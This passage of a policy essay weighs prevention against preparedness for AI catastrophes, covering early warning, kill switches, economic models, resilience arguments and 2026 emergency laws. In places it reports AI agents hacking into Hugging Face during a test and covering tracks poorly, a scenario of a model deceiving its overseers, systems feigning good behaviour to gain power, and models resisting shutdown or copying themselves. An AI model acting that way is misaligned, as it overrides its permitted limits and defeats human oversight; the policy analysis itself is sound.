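Early warning is the clearest example. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to report how much computing power they use and to register large training runs, since this shows in advance where new capabilities are most likely to appear, so defenders can prepare. Two American research agencies, for instance, funded work to secure infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. A register that lets a water company repair its systems in time would also let a regulator see which training run to stop, though this helps with prevention only if someone has the power to stop the run.

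Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, points out that most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot see into. As a stopgap, it suggests that outsiders monitor how systems behave through their public interfaces, as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books. It admits that this gives only a partial view. Such monitoring would miss unreleased models, which prevention at the source most needs to reach.

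Triggers and emergency powers connect a warning to a decision. Chatham House recommends that governments write contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met, including powers to demand data quickly and to restrict a system's operation temporarily. It also recommends judicial limits and strict transparency to prevent misuse. With a trigger, ministers argue about the threshold while they are calm, and a company with a product to launch can't reopen the argument when the condition is met. But somebody has to measure the condition, and a trigger tied to visible harm will take effect only after the harm has happened.

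Developers also need a way to stop their systems. Chatham House asks them to build "circuit breakers", which interrupt a system when it is about to produce certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut the system down or pause its use. MIRI's proposed off switch for AI development would apply the same idea on a much larger scale.

A country may be able to switch off an AI model but not dare to do it. If hospitals, payments and the power grid all depend on the model, switching it off would hurt many people at once, and officials facing an uncertain warning would be tempted to wait. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore proposes resilience to the shutdown itself, including national plans for supplying food and water while infrastructure is down. If a hospital can run on paper for a week, acting on a warning that may be false does less harm. This seems the best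 example of preparedness helping prevention, because it removes a legitimate reason for delay. Critics can also test any plan by asking whether the country could manage without the AI systems it might have to stop.

Treaties take years to negotiate, but governments may have only days to respond to a crisis. Chatham House argues that crises more often put existing forms of governance into effect than produce new ones, so diplomats should draft agreements beforehand. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolants, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before there was enough political support for it, which let governments adopt the amendment relatively quickly once that support existed. For AI, Chatham House says states would first have to agree on the core of a draft, including its scope, main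 obligations, wording and general approach to enforcement. It also recommends making the draft modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis, and preparing to use existing enforcement bodies.

The precedent is encouraging in that the Kigali draft was held until there was political agreement and came into force without a disaster. But it is a poor match for advanced AI, because hydrofluorocarbons came under a treaty that had been working for decades and states have no comparable treaty for AI. Chatham House itself expects binding global action on preventing autonomous systems from escalating a crisis to be "decades away at best". Critics can fairly reply that a treaty designed for the day after the first crisis gives up on preventing that crisis. Such a treaty could still prevent a second, worse crisis if the first is survivable, and governments could use the same draft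 earlier if public opinion or a near miss moved them to act.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which is another way to gain time. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, its maker can first give it to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get an equally good model. This both limits the model's spread and prepares society for it, so there is little need to class it as either prevention or preparedness. It assumes that defenders use the time well, that nobody steals the model during the delay, and that no rival releases an equivalent soon after.

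### When good defences make prevention look unnecessary

Economists have a way to check whether two kinds of protection support or replace each other. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes actions that lower the probability of a loss, called self-protection, from actions that lower its size, called self-insurance. Keeping petrol away from the boiler makes a house fire less likely, and a sprinkler makes it less damaging. Prevention lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, while preparedness mainly lowers its size.

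Consider a country that faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 units, an average loss of 10. Prevention costs 4 and cuts the chance to 4 per cent. That lowers the average loss by 6, to 4, so prevention is worth buying. Suppose the country can also buy preparedness for 1. The table shows how the result depends on what that preparedness does. The last three columns give the country's spending plus its average loss, so lower is better.

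| What preparedness does | Gain from prevention once the country is prepared | Total cost of prevention alone | Total cost of preparedness alone | Total cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the whole loss, from 100 to 50 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Halves only the recoverable 20, so the loss falls to 90 | 5.4 | 8 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Reduces the loss to 90 and gives early warning, so prevention cuts the chance to 2 per cent | 7.2 | 8 | 10 | 6.8 |

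If preparedness halves the whole loss, the six points of probability that prevention removes are worth only 3, which is less than the 4 they cost. A sensible government would prepare and drop prevention, at a total cost of 6. That choice is neither reckless nor fatalistic, because the country is better off when the disaster does much less damage. The case assumes that preparedness can make up for every part of the loss equally well, as insurance does for money, and that it works as planned. Bengio and colleagues' remark about untested measures is a reason to doubt that it would work as planned. A government that expected to halve the loss, dropped prevention and then found its plans useless would face the full average loss of 10.

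The answer changes if 80 of the 100 is irrecoverable, for example because it consists of deaths. Preparedness can then halve only the other 20, and prevention is worth 5.4, more than its cost of 4. With these costs, prevention is worthwhile whenever more than about 67 of the loss would remain after a good response (4 divided by 0.06), which happens when more than a third of the loss is irrecoverable. Cook and Graham, economists who wrote about irreplaceable goods, noted that Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with things the market can value, and no market sells a replacement for a human life. Extinction is the extreme case, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which calls prevention and resilience complementary, makes an exception for it. When the whole loss is irrecoverable, preparedness does not reduce the value of prevention, so it would be a mistake to relax about extinction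 because of a vaccine stockpile.

This second case still justifies prevention, but it doesn't support the view that the two work together. The cheapest choice is prevention alone, at 8, because once prevention is in place, the stockpile costs 1 and saves only 0.4 on average. A stockpile that cost less than 0.4 would be worth adding, and so would one that also protected against ordinary epidemics.

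Doing both is the cheapest choice only in the third case, where early warning lets prevention cut the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent. The gain from prevention is then 7.2, more than it would be without preparedness. This assumes that the preparedness programme provides the warnings at no extra cost and that somebody acts on them. The effect would be similar if preparedness instead made prevention cheaper. For example, if backup systems made shutdowns easier and cut the cost of prevention from 4 to 2, in a country where preparedness also halves the whole loss, doing both would cost 5 in total, compared with 6 for preparedness alone. The strong form of the complement view therefore depends on plans that include monitoring, shutdown powers and fallbacks.

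These figures are all for a country that bears the whole loss, judges by the average and faces only one kind of disaster. In practice, a limit on AI development might protect against both a recoverable cyber attack and an unrecoverable takeover. Better cyber defence would make the limit less useful only against the cyber attack. But cyber attacks are the disasters ministers have experienced, and if the political case for limits rests on them, good response teams could weaken that case without making a takeover less likely. Critics of preparedness have more reason to worry about this than about the effect of a single word in a strategy paper.

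In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) study how a whole country can provide Ehrlich and Becker's two protections for itself, lowering the chance of a loss and reducing its size. They imagine an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also put goods aside in dry years to use in flood years. Suppose each flood destroys goods worth 100 and the island saves enough to live equally well in wet and dry years. Saving that much costs it 50 a year with no dikes, about 17 with the six-foot dikes and about 9 with the higher ones. The dikes are valuable because they make the savings scheme much cheaper.

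If separate offices run the dikes and the stockpile, the dike office compares a flood year with a dry year, finds that people live equally well in both, and concludes that preventing floods brings no benefit. It builds nothing, and the island goes on paying 50 a year. Ihori and McGuire conclude that, without proper coordination, self-insurance "will push out self-protection completely". They call this self-inflicted moral hazard because nobody is trying to pass costs on to anybody else. The dike office just doesn't count the savings it would make for the stockpile office. They also say that most governments keep the two functions separate.

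This result is the best theoretical support for the critics, and it doesn't assume fatalism or bad faith. But it does assume that compensation leaves people as well off after the disaster as before, which no stockpile could do after a catastrophe that killed millions. A prevention office would therefore always have a reason to prevent such a catastrophe. The result fits recoverable incidents better, and a government could avoid the error by making one office responsible for both budgets, or by crediting the prevention office with whatever it saves the emergency planners.

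Companies raise a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. If the public pays for preparedness, developers stand to lose less from a disaster and have less reason to be careful. Commercial insurance shows how to avoid this. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, recalls Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that market insurance can go together with efforts to make a loss less likely. That can happen when insurers charge less to customers who reduce the chance of a loss. A levy on AI companies could work in the same way, paying for emergency plans and falling for developers who submit to inspection and hold back dangerous systems.

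## The case for resilience in place of restrictions on AI development

Some writers want governments to rely on resilience instead of restricting AI. The charge of conceding inevitability fits them best, because they openly say that nobody can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. Whether they also concede that catastrophe is inevitable depends on what they think is bound to happen.

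### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an older form of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do harm, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers once they appear and learn how to recover. He thought anticipation worked well when people could reliably predict a danger and knew how to stop it. With most new technologies, he argued, they can do neither, so they spend money guarding against many imagined dangers and have less left for the one they failed to imagine.

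He also objected to rules that forbid people to try something until they have proved it safe. People learn what is dangerous largely by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes, so such rules keep them from learning what would make them safer. Going without a new technology does harm too. A regulator who rejected every drug with an imaginable side effect would approve none, and patients would keep dying of diseases that the drugs could have treated.

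Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, over decades, with people and institutions shaping the result. They agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that precaution suits AI badly, because a system's risks are hard to establish before people use it. Their definition of resilience, taken from Marchant and Stevens, includes the idea that "changes are inevitable in complex systems". This claim is about change rather than catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act before any harm occurs, to reduce the harm from whatever changes come.

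### Why controls on the spread of AI might fail

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people and organisations can get powerful AI. These include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they expect such limits to become harder to enforce, and more intrusive, as more developers appear. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and criminals can ignore a licence.

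Proponents of resilience expect restrictions to fail suddenly. If a country's safety depends on keeping a model secret, a single theft can end that protection, and the country may have few other defenses. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies supplying models, so many products would depend on the same one. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a shared AI model could similarly expose every product built on it, and researchers outside the few approved companies would lack the access they need to study the model.

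Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the concentration of power for its own sake. They are more concerned about mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy than about a machine takeover, and they think these dangers grow when a few companies or officials control the technology. This is a strong objection to licensing, which lets a few approved firms keep developing AI. It is weaker against the worldwide halt that Krueger and MIRI want, because no company would be building the most powerful systems. But inspectors would need great power to enforce a halt, and people who fear concentrated power could object to that too.

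Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think anyone can calculate the risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, formulas like the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed can show how layers of protection interact, but governments can't use them to decide how much to spend. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI proves correct, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and rules that make developers disclose more. They admit that one group of their proposals, promoting competition through open-weight models, fails this test. It would spread power and help defenders but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing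 it cautiously and being ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. It defines extraordinary measures as those that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass the normal process of making law. It argues that nuclear controls worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent. Because freely available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months", it calls on governments to prepare for the day when dangerous capabilities "inevitably become widely available".

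Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for resilience with the history of cyber security. Worms once let teenagers bring down large commercial websites. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and issuing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Some of the testing tools could find flaws at a scale no human could match, and they were free to both attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

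They also argue against a common claim for preparedness, that it is easier to pass than restrictions. In the United States, they say, resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions also appeal to people's moral sense, because they burden the companies that create the risk. As a result, governments have done little about resilience.

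### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, puts more weight on the danger in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could soon help terrorists release new bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, that some will try, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she doubts that governments can keep the necessary AI from terrorists indefinitely.

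Her reason is the falling cost of matching any given level of AI ability, which Bernardi and colleagues also describe. A government can watch the few organisations able to build the best model in the world, but many others can soon afford to match it. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help a novice make smallpox, even if better ones exist. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

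She therefore proposes that governments use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and the moment bad actors can get it. During that time, they could help power companies and other operators strengthen their defences, build the best models' abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment.

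Suppose tests show that coming models will help criminals break into hospital networks, and that such models will be freely available in 18 months. If hospitals need 24 months to secure their networks, criminals will have six months to attack them. Officials could close the gap by persuading developers to delay open releases by six months, or by running the tests six months earlier. Toner supports both, and accepts limited nonproliferation for that purpose. With these invented figures, even a restriction of a few months is worth having if hospitals use the time, but otherwise it only postpones the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly allow for testing before release, which they say could give defenders time to prepare.

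### What each writer thinks is inevitable

Somebody may build a dangerous capability, it may then spread, and a catastrophe may follow. Writers who favour resilience take different views of each event.

| | Spread, once somebody has built the capability | First creation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Inevitable, within months | Not called inevitable, though they doubt that governments could enforce limits on building | Not inevitable; they call a machine takeover speculative |
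| Toner | Very hard to stop for long | Open to some control, because few can afford the largest computing clusters | Possible, and more likely if AI advances very fast |
| Mazarr | Not his subject | Expected, in many small steps | Not inevitable, though he expects a series of serious incidents |

People can accept that a capability will spread once it exists without accepting that somebody will build it. Expecting it to spread can even strengthen the case for preventing its creation. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody builds a system that can design new pathogens, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the system spreads. If spread is certain, the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent, and a treaty that halves the chance of creation reduces it by two percentage points. If governments could stop the spread half the time, and the system did no harm in its maker's hands, the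 chance of catastrophe would be 2 per cent and the same treaty would reduce it by only one point. Critics who want a halt can therefore agree with Toner about spread and use the point to argue for one. They still have to show that a halt can be enforced, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

Spread doesn't guarantee catastrophe either, since the 10 per cent depends on what defenders do. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. The 2025 essay also rejects technological determinism. The blogger oliviahelens quotes that passage in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, then argues that the essay understates AI's impact. But the agency Narayanan describes concerns what people do with AI, and he leaves little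 room for a decision not to build it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a takeover speculative in the sense that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Critics might reasonably call Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude complacent, but complacency is almost the opposite of fatalism. A government would be treating catastrophe as inevitable in practice only if it shared Toner's view of the danger and did nothing with the buffer.

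### Few developers, little time and irreversible mistakes

A small number of companies still build the most capable systems, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models "can directly affect risk". The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes an example. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at cyber attacks that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers caught up. This adaptation buffer existed because one company was ahead and chose to wait.

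Governments can also use that chokepoint. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon warned the White House on 12 June 2026 of a jailbreak in Fable, another Anthropic model. The White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the rule was too complicated to follow. The government has since lifted the order. Officials could act quickly because a single company controlled the models, which counts against the claim that restrictions cannot work. But customers who had not misused the models also lost access to them, as Narayanan and Kapoor had feared would happen under such measures.

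Toner herself says the buffer may be too short. Hospitals and power companies replace their systems slowly, while SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expects many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. The security firm Semgrep found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, slightly beat Anthropic's Claude at detecting one common kind of flaw, at about 17 cents per flaw found. Semgrep's co-founder added that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at the much harder task of turning a flaw into a working attack.

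Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people had begun to call Black October. He notes reports that cyber responders were strained, but sees this as "the system working" because more people were helping to repair software. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and a rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do. Even so, the rise is a poor sign for a strategy that needs schools and small hospitals to install every repair in time.

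Trial and error makes people safer only if they survive the errors. Toner excludes loss of control over AI from her argument for a similar reason. She writes that people have long experience with bad actors getting new weapons, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the trials would start small. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it a factory to run. But a system that behaved well in minor jobs to win a major one would pass such trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to detect it. Their answer therefore depends on people learning to detect deception before they give a system serious power, which Krueger and MIRI doubt will happen.

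### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of these views after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during testing in July 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, they write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. Their argument about small trials was about systems that organisations adopt, and no organisation had adopted these agents. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

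Narayanan and Kapoor now say AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, although in 2025 they worried that liability would discourage development. They also call for standards for how AI companies run themselves, as a way to "pace the frontier". Both proposals place duties on developers as well as on the rest of society, though neither limits what a company may build. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore closer to the defenders who want both prevention and preparedness than their 2025 essay suggests.

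Narayanan and Kapoor stand by their claim that AI risks grow gradually enough for people to respond. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. The incidents support the claim only weakly, because agents that hid their tracks well would not have appeared in the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the reaction will change how companies behave.

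### Restraint between great powers

Resilience has also become an alternative to military threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a coercive doctrine of prevention called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect rivals to sabotage its projects. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. Each might misread the other and start a war by mistake.

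Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI abroad and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to cripple by protecting and dispersing its data centres, strengthening its infrastructure and practising how to operate when systems fail. The model for this is the Cold War submarine, which made a surprise attack pointless because it could survive and retaliate.

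Under this plan, countries would refrain from attacking rivals or using AI to dominate them, but would not have to limit AI development. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country total control. He accepts that even a mistaken fear of a sudden leap could lead a country to strike. If a sudden leap did occur, strong infrastructure might not protect the country that fell behind.

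Some of his measures could also make a halt harder to negotiate. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Inspectors couldn't find a hidden data centre unless its owner agreed to reveal it.

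## What AI emergency plans and laws say about stopping development

Most AI emergency plans and laws don't treat catastrophe as certain, and most include prevention. The stronger evidence that they accept catastrophe is how little power they give anyone to stop a developer. By December 2026, European and Chinese officials could keep a model off their markets, but their powers centred on release rather than development. California, home to some of the largest AI companies, had no power to order an emergency shutdown.

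### What researchers assume will happen

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) define preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" sudden emergencies involving AI, so it includes prevention. They plan around several assumptions, including that AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. Their standard for these assumptions is "plausibility, not certainty", the same one officials use when they prepare for terrorist attacks.

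In one scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, an AI company uses a new model only internally, where it speeds up research about tenfold. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, but the managers keep using it because they fear a less careful rival would overtake them. An emergency plan that began when the model went on sale would come too late, so the researchers ask the American government to station auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. They also want a hotline for worried employees, regular drills, and "red lines" or triggers for emergency plans.

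A year later, there were still no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that legislators had already put "loss of control" into a California law and a federal bill without a shared understanding of what the phrase meant.

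Somani and colleagues call loss of control "increasingly plausible". They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They ask developers to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Their main recommendations to governments cover shared definitions, incident reporting, tracking of computing power and whistleblower protection. None of these measures would let an official stop a company from training a model.

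In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University plans for a later stage, when the AI systems are already running. He separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and proposes three classes of response for the first kind. Against a hostile AI system, officials would first isolate it and watch it more closely, then cut off networks and computing power. As a last resort, they would shut down power supplies and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. For accidents, such as AI systems competing for resources faster than people can follow, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. His plan does not cover detection, so someone else would have to identify the incidents that trigger these measures.

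Gruetzemacher has no response plan for incidents in which nobody could regain control, since by definition none would work. He doesn't treat this as a reason to surrender, as critics complain, but concludes that society should act beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if costly. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Krueger and MIRI would doubt that such controls could hold back a superintelligence, but Gruetzemacher relies on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around.

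In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) use "emergency preparedness" to mean measures that make a catastrophe less likely. Most other writers would call this prevention, so a critic who judged the paper by its title would misread it. They compare their subject to fire safety and say they care more about building codes that stop fires from starting than about fire escapes. They want regulators to make developers test models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to specific safeguards for models that cross a threshold.

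### Rules about release

In February 2025 the Chinese government added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, on a list whose heading Zhang and colleagues translate as "mass monitoring and prevention". The list includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, but also network data security, which people can protect, so being listed with earthquakes need not mean that AI disasters are considered inevitable. Under the Emergency Response Law behind the plan, the first phase of the work is prevention and preparedness, followed by monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

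An older set of rules matters more than the plan's wording. Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to register generative AI services that could sway public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment can block a release, but assessors check for things such as discrimination and respect for "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Because the requirement applies to public services, a company could train a dangerous model for its own use without an assessment.

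The EU's powers also focus on models already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also covers development. Companies that sign it must sort models into risk tiers by ability, including at least one tier that no existing model has reached, and estimate when they might pass the highest tier. They also test models at chosen points during development.

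Those estimates are the closest these rules come to "when, not if", because a company forecasts when it will reach a dangerous capability and then keeps working towards it. But the forecast is of a capability, not a disaster, and it gives regulators time to object as well as to prepare. The code also gives a company two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and filing a report doesn't count as admitting fault.

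American state laws leave the decision to stop with the developer. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, is similar. Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025).

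California's SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding. Under the law, the state can enforce a halt to training only if the developer has committed to one, for example by writing that it will stop training a model that can help design a pathogen.

### Promises that companies make to themselves

Company frameworks have the same basic form as the policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The developer sets thresholds, tests its own models and decides what to do if a model crosses one. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The second rule could stop a training run. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can make such promises quickly, and withdraw them, because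 they need nobody's permission.

Companies have also paused without a rule forcing them to. OpenAI did so in 2026 after incidents involving its agents. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next flagship model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, so the delay was a form of prevention, though a brief one. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, that smaller research projects would continue, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

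Anthropic therefore decided when to pause, for how long and with what exceptions, and no outsider could have ordered or extended the pause. Amodei made much the same point when he wrote that only law could ensure "widespread compliance". He wants companies to assess risks before every training run and a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies committed to internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee those teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). On 3 December officials and companies set deadlines for the companies to hire auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal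 standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The controls have a preventive aim: they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But none of the commitments lets an outsider halt a model, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. iDNES.cz reports that Trump does not share experts' fears of losing control of AI and maintains that its development cannot be slowed, so fatalism about catastrophe does not explain the weak text. He treats the technology as unstoppable but disaster as unlikely, which puts him closer to those who want resilience instead of restrictions than to the officials whom critics accuse of giving up.

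### Shutdown powers after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI had not released the model involved. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

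The bill might not have covered the breach that came just before it. It counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Hugging Face agents came out of a test, and OpenAI was not yet selling the model. The bill would also not cover a company that used a far more dangerous model only for its own research, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

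California's proposals would let the state shut down an AI model before a catastrophe happens. Kuang's (2026) *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* reports that alarm over rogue AI incidents led Newsom to order new rules in September and revive the idea of a kill switch. His officials published recommendations in November, with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order a shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

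CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use the power only if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, adds that companies' shutdown protocols would have to include stopping training and disabling autonomous agents. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Officials admit they would struggle to disable copies already running on servers the developer doesn't control, so the power is most useful before release.

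The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This power would work before any emergency. The release warns that the risk of catastrophe will grow if governments do not strengthen oversight. This conditional warning gives legislators a reason to act, but the recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes them.

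Congress received stronger proposals too. On 23 September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By early December, there were also three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Federal officials could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

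| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a halt | Trigger | What the halt covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services | In force | Regulators, by withholding approval | A failed security assessment | Public release |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Breach of the Act or a serious risk across the EU | Sale in the EU |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Only the developer | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | Whatever the framework covers |
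| White House accord | Voluntary | Only the companies | None | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Department of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | Systems that companies offer to others |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the company fails to act | Deployment and training |
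| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Department | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Release, internal use and the pace of development |
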